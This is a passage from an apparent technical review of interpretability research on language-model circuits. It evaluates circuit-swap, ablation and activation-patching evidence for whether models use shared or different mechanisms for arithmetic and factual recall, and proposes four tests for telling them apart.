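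Wu and colleagues also found a circuit for each of 1,000 individual prompts in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M, and report that different templates activate different circuits. For greater-than, this result seems to concern numbers rather than wording, because all the prompts follow the pattern "The war lasted from the year 1342 to the year 13" and the templates appear to differ only in the tens digit of the start year.

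The circuits for nine of the ten groups form a smooth continuum. This fits Hanna and colleagues' finding that neurons in GPT-2's MLPs respond to different but overlapping ranges of start years. The comparison may also produce some of the differences between circuits. The researchers always replaced the start year with 1301, which makes the endings 02 to 42 newly valid for a prompt about 1342, and 02 to 85 for one about 1385. Connections that affect the endings 43 to 85 could matter more for 1385 just because its comparison covers those endings.

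A swap between the 1340s and the 1380s would help settle this, but Wu and colleagues report only one swap, between two prompts about verb agreement. They measured the probability of the right verb forms minus the probability of the wrong ones.

| | Prompt A | Prompt B |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.35 | 0.12 |
| The prompt's own circuit | 0.34 | 0.07 |
| The other prompt's circuit | 0.26 | −0.22 |

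Prompt A's circuit made the model prefer the wrong verb on prompt B, while prompt B's circuit kept most of the right preference on prompt A. A swap can therefore fail badly, but this is only one pair, and it failed clearly in just one direction. For greater-than, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov's successful swaps between years, prices and lists provide evidence about changes in wording rather than changes in the numbers.

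Comparing faithfulness between start years would raise another problem. Faithfulness divides the circuit's effect by the full model's effect, so it can be very low just because the full model's effect is small. Here is an invented example:

| Start year | Effect in full model | Effect in circuit | Gap | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1385 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| 1303 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.17 |

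The circuit is off by the same amount for both years, but it looks much worse for 1303. Small effects are likely for such early years, because replacing 1303 with 1301 makes only two more endings valid. Wu and colleagues found that extremely poor scores on single prompts usually came from small effects like this. They recommend adding up the effects across prompts before dividing, which gives 0.46/0.56 = 0.82 in the example. Averaging the two scores gives 0.53.

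### Equations, word problems and code

Llama-3-8B's accuracy at multiplication depends heavily on the format. In tests by Naganna and colleagues, it got 75% of multiplications right when they were written as equations, 97% as Python code and 65% as word problems. The model might use a better mechanism for code, or it might use the same mechanism less reliably for equations and word problems.

For each format, the researchers listed the 200 most important neurons in each of the last 16 layers, 3,200 in total. For addition, 784 neurons were on all three lists, where chance would produce fewer than one. The remaining 2,416 neurons on each list were missing from at least one of the other two. Based on overlap alone, the formats might seem to use rather different mechanisms.

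Two ablation experiments suggest otherwise. When the researchers kept the shared neurons and replaced the other neurons in these layers with their averages, faithfulness for addition and subtraction stayed close to the full model's. For multiplication and division, it rose more gradually as more neurons were kept. When they removed only the shared neurons, faithfulness fell rapidly, while removing the same number of random neurons had little effect. Both experiments left the attention heads and the earlier layers intact.

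They then tried to repair wrong answers. If the model solved a multiplication as code but got it wrong as an equation, they copied the shared neurons' activations from the last token of the code prompt into the equation prompt. These were the success rates with code or word problems as the source:

| Operation | Wrong equations repaired |
|---|---|
| Addition and subtraction | Over 97% |
| Multiplication | 80% to 85% |
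| Division, from word problems | About 90% |
| Division, from code | Variable |

Copying random neurons fixed almost none of the failures. Naganna and colleagues conclude that the formats mostly share a circuit and that failures come from wrong activations in that circuit.

This conclusion is justified only for the last stage of the calculation. The prompts in each pair had the same operands and therefore the same answer. Many of the copied neurons respond to properties of the result, such as its last digit, so copying them may just transfer the answer the model already worked out from the code. The repair would then succeed even if the model had calculated that answer in a completely different way.

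A control with different operands could show more precisely what the neurons carry. If activations from a code prompt for 300 − 50 made the model answer 250 to "226 − 68 =", those activations would evidently carry the result of the subtraction. Naganna and colleagues included such a control, but they discuss only the findings for matching operands and random neurons.

The neuron labels moderately support the idea of a shared mechanism. For addition, 54% of the shared neurons matched exactly the same types of rule in all three formats, compared with about 5% expected by chance. For the other operations, the figure was only 20% to 25%, with 1% to 2% expected by chance. Some of the disagreement may be due to the 0.6 cut-off, since a neuron that scores 0.61 in one format and 0.59 in another gets a label only in the first.

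*All for One* (Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues, 2025) found a clearer difference in how the operands reach the last token. According to Naganna and colleagues, the paper identifies a small set of attention connections that is enough for plain sums and simple questions in words, but fails on word problems and code. These formats seem to need additional components to interpret the text.

The two results are compatible. The model may need different attention heads to find the numbers in a story and in an equation, then use the same late neurons to produce the answer. The heads may also differ less than this suggests, because showing that the connections for plain sums fail on word problems tests only one direction. If the connections for word problems also worked on plain sums, the model would just be using extra parts for word problems on top of a shared mechanism.

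### Four tests for a change of mechanism

These experiments suggest four tests for deciding whether a model uses different mechanisms for two sets of prompts:

1. Find a circuit for each set and swap the circuits in both directions.
2. Compare any shortfall with what chance and the search method produce.
3. Remove each circuit's distinctive parts, as well as testing whether the circuit works alone.
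4. Identify an intermediate quantity and check whether the model uses it in the same way on both sets.

Testing a circuit on other prompts is informative only if the circuit works on its own prompts. Rai and colleagues used edge attribution patching and tested 59 circuits, each on its own prompt variant, and 17 scored below 0.3. When such a circuit fails on other prompts, the failure isn't evidence about the model. Researchers should also test individual connections, because almost any circuit can pass a source-level test.

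The noise floor used by Rai and colleagues covers only the choice of test prompts. A new search could also find a different circuit, so researchers should repeat the search. They should also split the prompts at random and find a circuit for each part, for comparison. For the seven pairs of variants that failed in both directions, grouping by importance scores gave circuits with a clear boundary between the variants in four cases and a weaker one in another. Random splits gave a boundary in two of the seven, so the four clear boundaries are weaker evidence than they would seem on their own.

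Keeping only one circuit shows that it can produce the answer, but not that the model depends on it. The model may have backups, and several circuits may be sufficient, so researchers also need to test what happens when parts are removed. If removing the parts unique to each of two circuits harms only that circuit's prompts, the model depends on different parts for the two sets of prompts. Those parts may still perform the same computation, so researchers also have to compare the intermediate quantities.

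### Applying the tests to heuristic neurons

Nikankin and colleagues found their arithmetic circuits using mixed samples of problems, so the circuits' high faithfulness can't establish that a model handles all subtractions alike. A proper swap test would find one set of neurons using subtractions with results between 100 and 149 and another using results between 150 and 199, then try each set on the other group of subtractions. Neurons for narrow ranges should fail on the other group, but neurons for last digits and remainders should work on both. Finding neurons from random splits of the same subtractions would show how much the sets differ by chance.

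The removal experiments provide better evidence. Removing the neurons for a rule generally hurt performance more on sums that satisfy the rule than on other sums, so Llama3-8B very likely depends on partly different neurons for 226 − 68 and 45 − 12.

There is less evidence that the computation differs. In the most relevant experiment, Feucht and colleagues transferred a sum from a question about months into an ordinary addition problem. The result suggests that the model stores the sum in a similar form for both. The neurons they found for even and odd results also add to the same circle, so a model can use different neurons for different sums as part of one procedure, at least in addition. Researchers haven't traced the intermediate steps of subtraction and multiplication well enough to apply this test.

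### Applying the tests to linear maps

A linear relational embedding contains no heads or neurons to swap or remove, so some of the four tests don't apply to it. Rohweder and colleagues came closest to a swap by exchanging subject parts between maps. When they did this for capitals and largest cities, the only drop was from 12 right answers to 8, out of 22 countries.

This drop could easily be due to chance. If each country has a 12 in 22 chance of a right answer, then about 95% of the time, two random samples of 22 countries will differ by no more than about six right answers. The experiment therefore gives no good evidence of a difference between the two subject parts, though it also couldn't detect a moderate one. It tests the maps rather than the model's own components.

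A swap would be uninformative for chief executives because the map for them is so poor, like a circuit that fails on its own prompts. The difference in fit between capitals and chief executives is too large to be noise, but it doesn't show whether the model uses different parts for the two.

Hernandez and colleagues' edits test whether the model uses the directions in a map. But they change only the subject's vector, so they don't show which heads or neurons process it afterwards.

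Liu and colleagues came closer to testing the mechanism by removing relation-specific neurons. The effect between athletes' sports and positions went only one way, which suggests that one task may include part of the other, as with sums of two and three numbers. The difference between common and rare facts needs more caution, because the copying experiments show that frequency can change a circuit without changing what the model does.

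To find out whether a model retrieves capitals and chief executives by different mechanisms, researchers would have to find a circuit for each relation in the same model, using facts of similar frequency. They would then have to swap the circuits and remove the parts unique to each. If the same heads and neurons served both relations, the poor linear fit for chief executives would mean only that those parts compute a more complicated function for companies than for countries.
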